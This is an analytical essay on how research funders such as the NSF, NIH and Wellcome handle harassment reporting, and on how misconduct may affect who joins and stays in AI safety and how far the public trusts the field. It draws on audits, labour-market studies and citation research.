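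An accounting firm checked 100 randomly chosen organisations, each with more than $1 million in NSF funds, for the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF Award Recipient Compliance with NSF's Harassment Terms and Conditions* (2025). Only eight had reported a harassment decision in about five years. Two of the eight did so only because of the review, and three others reported late. The firm relied on what organisations disclosed, so it could not count any decisions they left out. Of the 100, 47 had broken at least one harassment condition. Of the 42 that had received conference grants, 23 could not produce a conduct policy for the conference.

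The NIH has published much fuller figures. *The National Institutes of Health Generally Implemented the Safe Workplace Federal Reporting* (2025), an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, counted 830 cases between January 2018 and May 2024. Individuals reported 699 of them (84%) and institutions only 131.

| Cases reported to the NIH | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
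| By institutions | 24 | 30 | 42 |
| By individuals | 138 | 156 | 150 |

Reports from institutions rose 75% in two years, while reports from individuals rose only about 9%. This suggests that the 2022 law led institutions to disclose more, not that harassment became more common. NIH officials also credited the law, along with their own publicity, for the increase. Neither agency's figures show whether harassment has fallen.

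The auditors examined 37 cases. Institutions had upheld the allegations in 24, and the NIH took some action against the researcher in all of those, such as removing them from the grant or from reviewing other people's applications. Of the 20 sampled cases that individuals had reported, institutions upheld eight. The auditors did not choose the cases at random, so these proportions may not hold for the rest. Institutions had missed the NIH's 30-day reporting deadline in four of the 15 sampled cases to which it applied, and the NIH had done nothing about it. In two cases the agency did not ask about the progress of an investigation for more than a year. The NIH has since promised to send warning letters about late reports.

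### Where the rules fail

A researcher can escape most reporting rules by leaving before a case ends. The NSF's definition of a finding requires a final outcome after any appeals, so if someone resigns before the employer has restricted their work, there may be nothing to report. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, asks only for upheld allegations, according to its *Preventing bullying and harassment in research and innovation*. Wellcome is better protected because it hears when an investigation opens. However, an innocent applicant may have to wait for an award until the investigation ends, and Wellcome may keep information for up to five years about an allegation that was not upheld.

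JD Supra's *As NIH Strives to Reduce Sexual Harassment, Many Details Remain Hidden* reports that some American universities helped accused researchers leave quietly by signing nondisclosure agreements with them and letting their grants move to new employers who suspected nothing. Michael Lauer, then the NIH official in charge of outside grants, said the agency could not stop this. In one case that auditors sampled, an institution was not fully open about a harassment case, and the NIH let several grants follow the researcher to a new employer.

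In February 2026, Congress required institutions to complete an investigation of a lead researcher or key person even after that person has left (U.S. Code, *Grant recipient requirements regarding harassment investigation and reporting*, 2026). The statute also lets the NIH refuse to transfer a grant while concerns remain unresolved and share investigation reports with other institutions it funds. NIH's *Recent Updates* (2026) explained the new duties to universities in August. The statute covers investigations that an institution has already begun, but the NIH's notice goes further and treats the duty to investigate as continuing after a resignation. The provision is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

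Definitions leave other gaps. A professor who bullies every student equally may break university rules without the university having to tell the NSF, because the agency's term covers only sexual harassment, sexual assault and harassment on other legally protected grounds. If a postdoctoral researcher harasses a student, the organisation must deal with it but need not tell the NSF. Rules that depend on grants also miss people who have no grant. The Cancer Letter's *House committee asks NIH about "pervasive culture of sexual harassment" in research* describes a congressional committee's complaint that someone accused of harassment still helped to lead an NIH committee after leaving a funded institution.

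Conditions can also give an employer a reason not to find misconduct. The NIH has no authority to investigate, and in an early set of its figures, more than 40% of the researchers named in sexual harassment complaints had faced no formal investigation by their employers. Suppose a nonprofit holds a $500,000 grant and thinks there is a 20% chance of losing it if it reports a finding. Reporting then has an expected cost of $100,000. If the funder would cut off $1 million in current and future funding after discovering a cover-up, but the chance of discovery is 5%, concealment has an expected cost of only $50,000. A director who cared only about money would therefore conceal the finding.

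The funder could change that calculation in two ways. If it promised to continue the grant under a new leader, and the chance of losing the money fell to 4%, honest reporting would cost an expected $20,000. If staff could complain directly to the funder, and the chance of discovery rose to 15%, concealment would cost an expected $150,000. Wellcome uses both methods to some extent. It lets anyone raise a concern, and it may reduce penalties for organisations that report their own breaches and deal with them properly. Most of the NIH's cases came from individuals, which shows how much a direct route for complaints matters.

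Letting people complain directly to a funder doesn't protect them from an unfair employer. In two of the sampled NIH cases, lead researchers had complained of harassment, but their institutions rejected the complaints and found that the researchers had broken rules. The NIH accepted those conclusions and opened cases against the researchers. The institutions may have been right, but if they were retaliating, the NIH had no independent way to find out.

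### The October 2026 call for reports

On 25 October 2026 Lorenz, Sarah Gokhale and a doctoral student named Geetha invited people to confidential calls about harassment and discrimination they could describe in AI safety and effective altruism. They plan to use what they hear to persuade Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others to require grantees to meet minimum standards. They also intend to recommend policies for organisations, events and shared offices, and to publish an open letter.

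The organisers accept firsthand accounts, and secondhand accounts from people who witnessed an incident or have evidence of it. Callers must give a name to whoever takes the call. They decide afterwards what the organisers may share, and can later withdraw permission, unless there is an imminent threat to someone's safety. The organisers work without funding and independently of their employers.

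Gokhale leads events at Coefficient Giving. Her knowledge of the foundation may help the campaign, but her job there complicates complaints about its staff. Callers can choose another organiser and ask that the other two not learn who they are, but all three can read the sign-up form, which asks for a name and email address. Someone with a complaint about Coefficient Giving would need to resolve this before filling in the form.

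The organisers acknowledge that they do not know everything each funder already requires, though they were disappointed by what they did know. Callers' accounts will not show how common harassment is, but they could show where procedures fail, for example if several callers from different organisations had nobody independent to complain to. A funder could act on that without deciding whether each allegation was true.

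### The case for conditions in AI safety

One foundation supplies most of the field's philanthropic money, so a few changes to its grant agreements could reach many organisations that no professional society or university oversees. Grantees would find the conditions hard to ignore because a foundation officer in AI safety may know the director of every organisation the foundation funds, whereas the NSF and the NIH fund thousands of institutions and struggle to notice late reports.

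A threat to withdraw funding is harder to carry out. Stan reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Cutting off an organisation that depends so heavily on one funder would punish the whole staff, including whoever had complained. Ana might keep quiet to save her colleagues' jobs. A funder could avoid this by following Wellcome and the NSF, which can replace the person in charge and keep the project going.

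Grant conditions would not cover mentors who work for AI companies, because a foundation has no grant to withhold from them. It could refuse to fund fellowships that use mentors whose employers won't investigate complaints, but mentors are already scarce.

The most serious objection is that grantmakers would be judging people they know. The NIH and Wellcome partly avoid this by relying on the employer's investigation. A nonprofit with nine staff may be unable to run an investigation that anybody trusts, and the foundation would then be tempted to decide for itself. The officer who handles Ana's grant is an old friend of the mentor. Even if the officer withdrew, a colleague might have funded the mentor's work or hope to do so.

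Grantmakers can already turn down an applicant because of a rumour. A written rule that a funder will act only after an independent inquiry, with a chance for the accused to reply, could protect that applicant as well as Ana. It would work only if grantmakers also stopped acting on rumours, and outsiders could not check whether they had.

Written conditions also give funders more power, which they can use for other purposes. According to *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026), the NSF's draft guidance would let the agency remove a lead researcher or end an award because its priorities had changed. An AI safety foundation with broad discretion over "conduct" could similarly drop a grantee who had criticised it. Narrow conditions about procedure carry less of this risk. A funder could require grantees to name an outside contact, begin an inquiry within a set time, finish it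 even if the accused leaves, and protect complainants from retaliation, without claiming a general right to judge character.

People need a way to report a funder's staff to someone outside the foundation. Inspectors general examined the NSF's and NIH's rules, but a private foundation has no inspector general unless it appoints one. Several funders could share the cost of an outside investigator, as they could for an ombuds office, but each would have to let the investigator examine its own staff.

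Small groups would also need that investigator because they could not handle the paperwork and inquiries alone. According to the University of Oxford's *Research funder policies and requirement on bullying and harassment*, a head of department, the director of research services and personnel staff agree on what to tell the funder in a disclosure, and the university has had to assess whether data protection law allows it to share the information. Almost half of the organisations in the NSF review broke a condition, and all of them had more than $1 million in NSF funds. A group of four people would probably do worse under the same rules. Funders could give small grantees a short model policy and free use of the outside investigator, and require detailed reporting only from larger ones. Researchers who hold grants personally have no employer to investigate a complaint, so their grant agreements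 would have to name the outside investigator.

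## Effects on who enters and stays in the field

If Ana's director drops her complaint and her funder never hears of it, AI safety may lose others besides Ana. A colleague who saw how the director handled the complaint may resign. A student who hears the story may choose another field, and men who have done nothing wrong may stop inviting junior women to work with them.

No published study appears to have measured how many people have left AI safety because of misconduct. The best evidence comes from studies of Swedish workers, Finnish police records and American economists. They show that such losses are plausible, but none covers a field as small as AI safety.

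### People who leave after harassment

The broadest evidence comes from a Swedish study, *Sexual Harassment and Gender Inequality in the Labor Market* (Folke and Rickne, 2023). Folke and Rickne used a government survey of working conditions in which about 40,000 respondents reported whether they had experienced unwanted sexual advances or sexist hostility from managers or colleagues in the previous 12 months. They linked the answers to official records of the whole Swedish workforce to see how many men worked in each workplace and who later moved.

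Folke and Rickne found that women who reported harassment were about 5 percentage points more likely than other women to have left their workplace three years later, according to a research summary, FREE Policy Briefs' *Discrimination in Work Conditions* (2026). The gap among men was about 3 points. The researchers accounted for differences in age, education, family and country of birth, but they could not rule out every other explanation, since a badly run workplace may produce both harassment and other reasons to leave.

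The 5 points describe moves from one employer to another. They don't show how many women left their occupation, which matters more for AI safety. A Swedish nurse who leaves one hospital can usually find another, but Ana would be looking for work among a few dozen organisations whose directors may know her mentor, so leaving her employer is more likely to mean leaving the field. The shortage of alternatives could also keep people like her in their jobs, in which case AI safety would have fewer departures than Sweden and more people working beside someone who had harassed them.

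Most public accounts from AI safety come from women who changed employer or city and stayed in related work. Lorenz now works at FAR.AI, and one of the women who spoke to Bloomberg still works in AI in Canada. In 2023, one of the women who had spoken to TIME wrote under a pseudonym on the Centre for Effective Altruism's forum that harassment had needlessly held back her career in alignment research, and that she had found a safer research community in another city. No formal process has tested her allegation.

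These accounts can't show that most people stay, because people who have left for medicine or banking have little reason to write a long post on an effective altruism forum, and reporters looking for people in AI are unlikely to find them.

### Colleagues who leave after seeing how managers respond

Most surveys of harassment rely on people's own reports and don't identify who was responsible. *Violence against Women at Work* (Adams-Prassl, Huttunen and colleagues, 2024) avoided both problems by linking Finnish police reports from 2006 to 2019 to employment and income records. This let the researchers follow the person attacked, the person identified as the attacker, and everyone else at the firm. According to Microeconomic Insights' summary of the study, the attackers were overwhelmingly men, while about half the people they attacked were women.

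Attackers and victims both had lasting losses of work and income, but men who attacked a female colleague faced much milder consequences than men who attacked a male one. Adams-Prassl and colleagues attribute part of the difference to economic power, because men who attacked women tended to have more of it relative to their victims.

Adams-Prassl and colleagues found that after a man attacked a female colleague, the number of other women at the firm also fell, but only at firms with male managers. The one difference they identified was that female managers fired the perpetrators.

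This is the strongest available evidence that a manager's response affects whether other people stay, but it doesn't prove that firing the attacker kept women at the firm. Managers weren't assigned to firms at random, and firms run by women may also differ in industry, size or the number of women they already employ. An assault serious enough to reach the police is also much more severe than the sexist remarks that make up most harassment, so the effect may not be the same size when the complaint is about a rude supervisor.

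Women could also have stayed away from these firms because other women had warned them. Adams-Prassl and colleagues tested this in an early version of the Finnish study by looking at hiring within networks. They found no change, which they took as evidence against an effect of whisper networks on hiring. AI safety could well be different, because employers there often hire through acquaintances and a warning would reach a large share of potential applicants.

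AI safety has at least one public example of someone leaving an employer over its handling of a misconduct case. Sarah Gokhale says she left the Centre for Effective Altruism over its handling of Lorenz's case. She went to Coefficient Giving, so she stayed in the field. In Lorenz's call for incident reports, Gokhale writes that she sees sexual harassment and discrimination in AI safety every week. That is one person's observation, and she doesn't describe the incidents.

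Even one such departure matters in a small organisation. Suppose three of the nine people at Ana's nonprofit are women. If Ana leaves and another woman follows because of how the director treated Ana, women's share of the staff falls from 33% to 14%, or one in seven. The director could not have fired the mentor, who works elsewhere, but he could have paused their joint paper while someone looked into the complaint, and his staff would have noticed whether he did.

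### People who never apply

Someone who never applies for a job leaves no complaint, exit interview or employment record, so Folke and Rickne ran an experiment. They asked about 4,000 employed Swedes to choose between invented job offers with randomly varied wages and conditions. Some offers included a short story about harassment at the workplace, of the kind an applicant might hear from a friend.

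On average, people treated a story of harassment as if the job paid 10% less. The equivalent pay cut was 17% when the victim was of the respondent's own sex and 6% when the victim was of the other sex. According to FREE Policy Briefs, men and women otherwise reacted about equally.

Suppose a nonprofit offers $100,000 for a job, and two equally good candidates, a woman and a man, both hear that a woman there was harassed. The job is now worth about as much to her as one that pays $83,000 elsewhere, and about as much to him as one that pays $94,000. To make up for this, the nonprofit would have to offer her about $120,500 and him about $106,400. If it doesn't raise its offers, it will probably end up with more male applicants, even though both candidates dislike harassment and nobody has discriminated against the woman.

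The choices were hypothetical, and applicants to AI safety may behave differently from employed Swedes. Many believe the work is unusually important, so they might accept bad conditions that would put off applicants in other fields. The strongest candidates, however, usually have offers from technology companies and can easily avoid a place with a bad reputation. The women who still apply may be those with the fewest alternatives, who also have the most to lose by complaining.

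A false rumour can also discourage applicants. The respondents could not check the stories, and neither can a student who reads an accusation on a forum. An organisation that investigated and rejected a complaint can lose the same applicants as one that ignored a true complaint, unless it publishes enough for an outsider to tell the difference.

The Swedish survey also suggests that a shortage of women can sustain itself. Women and men each reported more harassment in workplaces with more of the opposite sex. Folke and Rickne found that women experienced three times as much harassment from managers and colleagues as men did. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for personal characteristics and who supervised whom.

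In Folke and Rickne's model, a job's value to a worker depends on its wage and on the risk of harassment for people of that worker's sex. Because this risk rises with the share of the other sex, each woman who turns down a male-dominated workplace makes it slightly less attractive to the next woman. Higher pay partly makes up for the risk. Workplaces with 10 percentage points more men paid comparable staff about 1% more, so a woman who moved from a workplace with 50% men to one with 80% might earn about 3% more.

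If a 50% chance of an incident like those in the experiment bothers her half as much as a certain one, a 3% raise makes up for the move only when the move increases the chance of such an incident by less than about 18 percentage points (3 / 17 ≈ 0.18). Nobody knows how likely such incidents are in AI safety.

### Colleagues who avoid working together

Publicity about harassment can lead men, including those who would never harass anyone, to avoid women. *The Unintended Consequences of #MeToo* (Gertsberg, 2023) examines whether this happened among economists. Gertsberg chose economics because its researchers pick their own co-authors and list even early projects on their CVs. In a laboratory science, the head of the laboratory usually decides who works with whom, so any avoidance would be harder to see.

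Gertsberg collected the CVs of 83 women who had earned doctorates in 2014 or later and held junior posts at the top 100 US economics departments when the #MeToo movement began in October 2017. She counted the new projects each woman started between 2015 and 2020, and with whom. After #MeToo, each woman started on average 0.7 fewer projects a year. Projects with men accounted for 60% of the fall, about 0.4 a year, and nearly half of that was a decline in projects with new male co-authors at the woman's own university. Projects with tenured men fell more steeply than projects with junior men. The women did not make up for the fall by starting more projects alone or with other women.

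Junior men started as many projects as before. They began fewer with women and replaced them with projects with men.

The main weakness of the study is that #MeToo reached every US university at once, so no unaffected departments could serve as a comparison. Gertsberg instead used junior men at the same universities as the comparison group, repeated the analysis for an earlier period when nothing comparable had happened, and checked whether the 2016 election or the pandemic could explain the change. She acknowledges that she can't exclude another cause.

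Gertsberg's evidence that men feared accusations is indirect. The fall in collaboration between junior women and men was concentrated in universities that had a harassment policy vague about what it forbade and many public cases. In 2020 the US government changed its rules for universities in ways that gave more protection to people accused of harassment and less to people who reported it. Collaboration then recovered more at universities that depended more on federal money, and so had more reason to comply. Gertsberg also found posts on an anonymous economics forum by men who said they intended to stop working with women, though she calls these anecdotal.

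A revised version of the study, which covers finance as well as economics, reaches much the same conclusion. Gertsberg reports that the fall was smaller at universities where both women and men spoke publicly about gender issues, and that working less with men did not improve junior women's research. She interprets the result as a breakdown in trust. The study measures research careers, so it does not count the benefit of any decline in harassment.

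Another study of economists had more mixed results. In *Coauthorships in Economics Post #MeToo*, Amano-Patiño, Davenport and colleagues (2023) examined papers in two leading working-paper series from 2004 to 2020. Men included more women among their co-authors after #MeToo, but economists formed fewer new partnerships overall, mainly because they started fewer with junior colleagues. Both results could hold if men added women who were already established or whom they already knew, and formed fewer partnerships with newcomers. Amano-Patiño and colleagues describe their draft as preliminary.

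Cheng and Hsiaw's model of reporting implied that managers might mentor less when the risk of accusation rises, and Gertsberg's figures fit that prediction. To put a mentor's choice in the same terms as Ana's, suppose he values supervising a particular fellow at 1 and puts the harm to him of an unfair accusation at 50. He will avoid her if he thinks the chance of one is above 2%. A procedure that let him answer the complaint before an impartial person might reduce that harm to 25, and he would then supervise her unless he thought the chance was above 4%.

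By this reasoning, fair treatment of the accused also protects junior women's access to mentors. But a procedure that protects the accused by making complaints very hard to prove makes it more likely that judges won't believe Ana and that she suffers retaliation for nothing. Clearer rules avoid this risk because they don't require a higher standard of proof, and Gertsberg recommends that organisations state plainly which behaviour they forbid.

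Mentors in AI safety fellowships have a good deal of choice over whom they accept, and programmes that accept fewer than 3% of applicants always have other strong candidates. A mentor who quietly prefers men because he fears an accusation is discriminating against women, but he would never have to explain any single rejection. A programme could detect the pattern by comparing the share of women among each mentor's applicants over several years with the share among those he accepts.

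### Private parties and professional standing

A dispute in November 2026 concerned a less direct way of discouraging women. The Washington Free Beacon reported on private sex parties in the San Francisco Bay Area, and wrote that some women in AI felt pressure to attend because influential people went. The parties involve role-play within limits agreed on beforehand. According to state records from 2023, the managers of the company that runs the parties included three people who had worked in AI. Attending or organising such a party is lawful private conduct.

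The evidence of pressure is thin. Tech Times UK's *Women in AI Say They Felt Pressured To Attend 'Consensual Non-Consent' Parties* (2026) points out that the report did not show that any AI company expected staff to attend, or that any woman's career suffered because she stayed away. The report also contained no detailed first-hand account of who applied the pressure. At least one woman alleged that she was sexually assaulted at an event, but the report did not say when, or whether the police or anyone else had investigated, and it did not connect the listed managers with the allegation.

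Much of the argument centred on an AI researcher's remark that he "absolutely" thinks more highly of AI safety experts when he learns they have attended these parties, because he considers attendance a "strong signal" of free thought. This was his own judgement, and nobody has shown that an employer, fellowship or funder shares it.

Critics of the remark still have a reasonable worry. If attending the parties raises someone's standing, staying away lowers it by comparison, even if nobody applies any pressure. Suppose an evaluator must choose 25 people from 100 men and 100 women who are equally good, and 20 of the men and five of the women have been to the parties. If he uses attendance to break the tie, he chooses those 20 men and five women instead of about equal numbers of each. The figures are invented, but they show how he could exclude most of the women without wanting to. He would also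 exclude many men, including those whose religion or marriage keeps them away.

Earlier critics had also separated the parties from their effect on careers. One person Salon (2024) interviewed said that the parties were not the problem. She objected to organisers who used their influence, knowingly or not, to draw in people who had not sought the experience, and was particularly concerned about people who had just moved to San Francisco. Joseph (2024), in *CNC, LSD, and AGI*, wrote that her criticism of the city's AI scene was not an attempt to pry into private lives. She posted it only after she arrived in Montreal, where she felt safe enough to do so.

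On the other side, Reason's *AI orgy gossip gets packaged as #MeToo* (2026), by Elizabeth Nolan Brown, argues that the story was mostly moralising about adults with unusual tastes, and that the claim about women's careers served to make gossip look like news. Brown notes that the Bay Area has attracted sexual experimentation for decades. She found no hint that company leaders had pressed women to attend the parties, or that anyone discussed them at the office. She would skip a party herself if colleagues might be there, so she and the critics agree that mixing work and sex parties can be uncomfortable, but they disagree about whether anyone's career depends on attending.

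Women in AI disagree about this, and a ban on the parties would treat consenting adults, including women, as if they had done something wrong. Organisations can leave people's private lives alone and still tell interviewers, mentors and grant evaluators to disregard them. This rule would apply equally to parties, churches and group houses. It would be hard to enforce in AI safety, because a reviewer may have met the applicant at one of them. With a written rule, a newcomer would still know that she can decline an invitation, and she could cite the rule if an evaluator brought the matter up.

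### What a small gap does over a career

Small differences add up when people must pass several steps. Suppose 100 women begin a fellowship, and the steps are finishing it, finding a job in the field and staying for five years. If 80% pass each step, 51 remain at the end (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). If 75% pass each step, 42 remain. With a difference of 5 points at each step, the field keeps nine fewer women, a drop of almost a fifth.

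The table adds 100 men, of whom 80% always pass each step, so that 51 men remain in every row.

| Women who pass each step | Women who remain | Women's share of those who remain |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51 | 50% |
| 79% | 49 | 49% |
| 75% | 42 | 45% |
| 55% | 17 | 25% |

The second row is the closest to the Swedish result, in which the 5-point gap applied only to women who reported harassment. If a fifth of the women in a field are harassed and each is 5 points less likely to pass a step, the rate for all women falls by one point, from 80% to 79%. Over three steps, the field loses about two additional women for every hundred who started. For the rate among all women to fall to 75%, harassed women would have to be 25 points less likely to pass each step.

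Departures of people who were harassed may be a small part of the total loss. Rumours and avoidance could matter more, because they also affect women who haven't been harassed. If senior men stop proposing projects to women, every junior woman in the department loses opportunities. Misconduct would still be serious if it changed the share of women by only one percentage point, because it harms the people it happens to.

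The last row shows how large the gap between men's and women's losses would have to be for a field that starts with equal numbers to end up three-quarters male. Barely half the women could pass each step. A gap that wide would be hard to miss, so where women are a small minority, many of the causes probably come before the first step.

The 2020 survey of effective altruism, in which under 30% of respondents were women, is a poor guide to women's share of AI safety in 2026. It is six years old, includes people who work on global poverty and animal welfare, and depends on who chose to answer. Women's share could be lower in technical research, which recruits from computing and mathematics, and higher in policy or operations.

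Even an exact and recent figure for the share of women in the field would not show the effect of misconduct. If a fellowship recruited only from a subject in which a quarter of the students were women, and treated everyone alike, about a quarter of its fellows would be women. Hiring through friends can also keep the share low, because a mostly male group tends to know and recommend men. Some women may stay away because they dislike the field's ideas, its shortage of permanent jobs or the expectation that they will move to Berkeley or London. A rising share would be just as hard to interpret, because fast growth in the number of women applying could hide heavy losses.

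Programmes could narrow down the possible causes by publishing women's share of applicants, accepted fellows, graduates and people still in the field two years later. If the share is low among applicants and then holds steady, the cause is in recruitment, including the field's reputation. If it falls after people arrive, something in the programmes or workplaces is the more likely cause. Small programmes could pool several years of figures, as they could for complaints.

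To count departures due to misconduct, somebody would have to ask the people who left. The confidential calls that Lorenz and her colleagues are holding can't produce a count, because they don't start from a list of everyone who might have left. An outside firm could work from a list of former fellows, contacting every graduate of the 2026 programmes after two years and asking those who had left to choose from a range of reasons that includes misconduct.

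Surveying one year's graduates would be enough for a rough estimate of the share of women who leave the field because of misconduct. If 700 of the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected to graduate in 2026 are women, half of them answer, and 3% of those say they left because of misconduct, that would be about ten women, with a margin of error from roughly 1% to 5%. Nonresponse would be a bigger source of uncertainty, because women who left angry might be either the most or the least likely to respond.

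## Effects on public trust

Suppose a newspaper reports that the director of Ana's nonprofit ignored her complaint. Most readers have never heard of the organisation and cannot inspect its procedures or talk to its staff. Their conclusion should depend on how often such stories appear about good organisations compared with bad ones.

### What a scandal tells an outsider

In a hypothetical field of 100 organisations, 80 are well run and 20 are badly run. Over a few years, misconduct cases become public at 10% of the well-run organisations and 40% of the badly run ones, or eight of each. For a reader who knows only that an organisation has had a public case, the chance that it is well run falls from 80% to 50%.

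Suppose an organisation can announce its misconduct case before a reporter does, and that six of the eight well-run organisations and two of the eight badly run ones do so.

| What the reader learns | Well run | Badly run | Chance that it is well run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| A case became public | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| The organisation announced it first | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| The press exposed it first | 2 | 6 | 25% |

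An organisation that announces its own misconduct case recovers most of the lost trust. To recover all of it, well-run organisations with a case would have to be four times as likely as badly run ones to announce it. Announcements also make silence look worse, since an organisation that waits for the press is probably badly run. But if every badly run organisation issued a prompt statement, readers could infer nothing from one, and the chance that an organisation with a case is well run would return to 50%. Badly run organisations would find it harder to imitate an outside investigation whose findings must be published.

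The result also depends on how hard reporters look. If they looked hard enough to expose 30% of the well-run organisations and 60% of the badly run ones, an exposed organisation would have a 67% chance of being well run. Readers seldom know how many organisations a reporter examined before finding a story.

Outsiders often judge the whole field of AI safety by one organisation, and may then doubt the field's research as well. Few of them can check a forecast about advanced AI, so they rely on the candour of the people who made it. A director who hid a complaint has given them a reason to doubt that candour, although a badly handled complaint is not evidence that an experiment gave the wrong result.

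### Climate scientists after the 2009 email leak

Climate science offers one of the few cases where researchers surveyed the public before and after a scandal. In November 2009 someone released emails between climate scientists in England and the United States without permission, and critics alleged that the messages showed data manipulation. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared national surveys from 2008 and 2010 and found significant declines in Americans' belief in climate change, sense of its risks and trust in scientists.

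According to an earlier working paper with the same title, *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, the loss of trust appeared mainly among people with strongly individualistic or politically conservative views. Americans overall still trusted scientists more than any other source of information about global warming. The leak may therefore have mostly given people who already leaned towards doubt a reason to doubt more. A deep recession and a change of president also came between the two surveys, so the emails may not account for the whole decline.

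Several inquiries in Britain and the United States later found no evidence that the scientists had fabricated or manipulated data. A review commissioned by the University of East Anglia, where many of the emails originated, criticised the university and its scientists for a lack of openness. The working paper's survey took place in December 2009 and January 2010, before any of these inquiries had reported. Trust had already fallen by then, and the survey cannot show whether the later findings restored it.

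Harassment inquiries are no quicker. Effective Ventures published its findings about Owen Cotton-Barratt 11 months after TIME's article, by which time some readers had probably stopped following the story. The climate case is otherwise an imperfect comparison, because the emails concerned the research itself. Outsiders can learn something about the people from a harassment case, but almost nothing about their data.

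### How researchers treat the accused and their colleagues

Researchers can react to misconduct by citing someone's work less. In *Allegations of Sexual Misconduct, Accused Scientists, and Their Research*, Widmann, Rose and Chugunova (2023) followed 212 scientists at American research universities whose cases became public between 1998 and 2019. Every case had gone beyond an allegation. An institution or court had made a finding, or the scientist had admitted the conduct, settled, lost their post or left before an investigation ended. Some of the 212 therefore never had a finding against them. Widmann and colleagues read the press coverage of 40 randomly chosen cases and found none in which the allegations proved false.

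One study compared each accused scientist's earlier articles with up to ten others from the same journal issue. After the case became public, yearly citations to the accused scientist's articles fell by an average of 5.25% relative to the others. Nearly all the decline came from people close to the accused.

| Who was citing | Change in citations |
|---|---|
| Former co-authors | −28.7% |
| Co-authors of former co-authors | −8.0% |
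| More distant researchers | No significant change |

Citations fell by about the same amount whether a large national newspaper covered the case (5.3%) or not (5.4%). Widmann et al. conclude that researchers learn of such cases from their colleagues. This suggests an unusually strong reaction in AI safety, where many people have worked with the accused or with someone who has.

Another of their results suggests the opposite. In fields where women were less than 20% of authors in 2000, which include computer science, the decline was 0.8% and could have been due to chance, compared with 5.7% in other fields. Widmann and colleagues point to the culture of the fields with few women as a possible cause, though such fields differ in other ways too. AI safety is closely connected, and at least its technical work is largely a branch of computer science, so the study does not show which effect would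 be stronger there. Rion (2025), in *Does the Scientific Community Sanction Sexual Misconduct?*, summarises the published version, which covers 210 scientists and reaches the same main conclusions.

Researchers may stop citing a colleague accused of misconduct even if they still believe his work, either to punish him or to avoid seeming to condone what he did. Articles by former co-authors cited the accused 38.5% less when the first author was a man and 19.8% less when the first author was a woman, which Widmann and colleagues interpret as men distancing themselves from him. In the years that followed, 43.4% of the accused stopped publishing, compared with 24.8% of similar scientists.

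Maimone, Appel and colleagues, in *Citation penalties following sexual versus scientific misconduct allegations*, found that scholars could lose more citations after allegations of sexual misconduct than after allegations of scientific misconduct. They examined 31,941 publications by 172 accused and comparison scholars in 18 disciplines. Citations fell significantly within three years of a public allegation of sexual misconduct, but not after an allegation of scientific misconduct, according to UC San Diego's *Scholars Accused of Sexual Misconduct Are Cited Less* (2025). This is surprising, because only allegations of scientific misconduct give readers a direct reason to distrust the work. With so few scholars, however, the study could have missed a moderate fall in citations after those allegations.

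Formal findings of research misconduct do measurable harm, some of it to innocent people. *Guilt by association*, by Hussinger and Pellens, examines cases that the US Office of Research Integrity investigated between 1993 and 2008, mostly in medical research. Other researchers afterwards cited the guilty scientists' earlier collaborators, who had no connection to the misconduct, 8% to 9% less often than a comparison group.

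Hussinger and Pellens attribute this to stigma by mere association, in which people suffer for a connection they made before anyone knew of the wrongdoing. They cite research on Hollywood's Red Scare showing that actors who had merely worked with someone on the blacklist became less likely to win film roles. The Office of Research Integrity published the names of the guilty and detailed accounts of each case, but this did not fully protect the innocent. Vague reports may do more harm. If a newspaper describes an unnamed "prominent AI researcher" and readers can think of 40 men who fit, all 40 fall under some suspicion.

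Colleagues who expect this treatment have a reason to keep quiet. Ana's director is writing a paper with her mentor and could lose readers if her complaint became public, even though the director has harassed nobody. Hussinger and Pellens studied research misconduct, so the effect may be larger or smaller for harassment, but the director would have the same incentive.

### Whether admitting a fault restores trust

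Scientists who correct their own mistakes seem to lose little. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) found that after a journal retracted one article, citations to each of the author's earlier articles fell by an average of 6.9% a year. The loss disappeared when the authors had reported the error themselves. *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2015) found a 10% fall after retractions and attributed it to colleagues inferring that the earlier work had been mediocre.

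People who report their own errors have usually made honest ones, while someone who invented data has a strong reason to hide it. Lu and colleagues' result is therefore consistent with readers treating disclosure as a sign that a scientist is honest, and does not show that a fraudulent scientist could escape the penalty by confessing.

Experiments on harassment avoid this problem because researchers decide at random which response each participant reads about. *How Organizational Responses to Sexual Harassment Claims Shape Public Perception* reports four experiments with 1,534 participants. In the first, 447 people read a brochure about an invented company, and some also read that it faced a harassment lawsuit. Those who read about the lawsuit rated the company's gender equality at 2.76 out of 7, compared with 5.22 among the others, and found the company a much less attractive place to work.

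Participants drew strong conclusions from claims that were only allegations. UCLA Anderson Review's *#MeToo* describes a related test in which 416 people were somewhat more likely to blame a company's culture when a manager faced a harassment claim than when he faced a fraud claim (4.62 against 4.05 on the same scale). In another test, 483 people read about different responses to a complaint. They rated a company that listened to the woman and showed her consideration about as highly as a company with no complaint at all. They rated a dismissive company lower than one that gave no response.

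The considerate response also made participants think the company was committed to due process, so outsiders did not seem to see care for the complainant as conflicting with fairness to the accused. But participants knew nothing else about the company, answered minutes after reading, and had to accept its own account of its conduct. A real complainant may publish a different account, as Lorenz did. The Centre for Effective Altruism confirmed the outline of her story four days later. In the table above, the Centre would belong among the organisations that others exposed first, although its chief executive's prompt admission gave readers better evidence than a denial would have.

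Self-criticism can also help individual researchers. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) reports two studies with 702 participants, in which people trusted researchers more when they criticised their own work and planned reforms. In the second study, most of the difference came from lower ratings of the researcher who offered no self-criticism. A commitment to reform helped regardless of how extensive the reforms were, so public opinion may not force organisations to improve. PauseAI's harassment policy, whose outside contact is still to be confirmed, might reassure a casual reader as much as a working system would.

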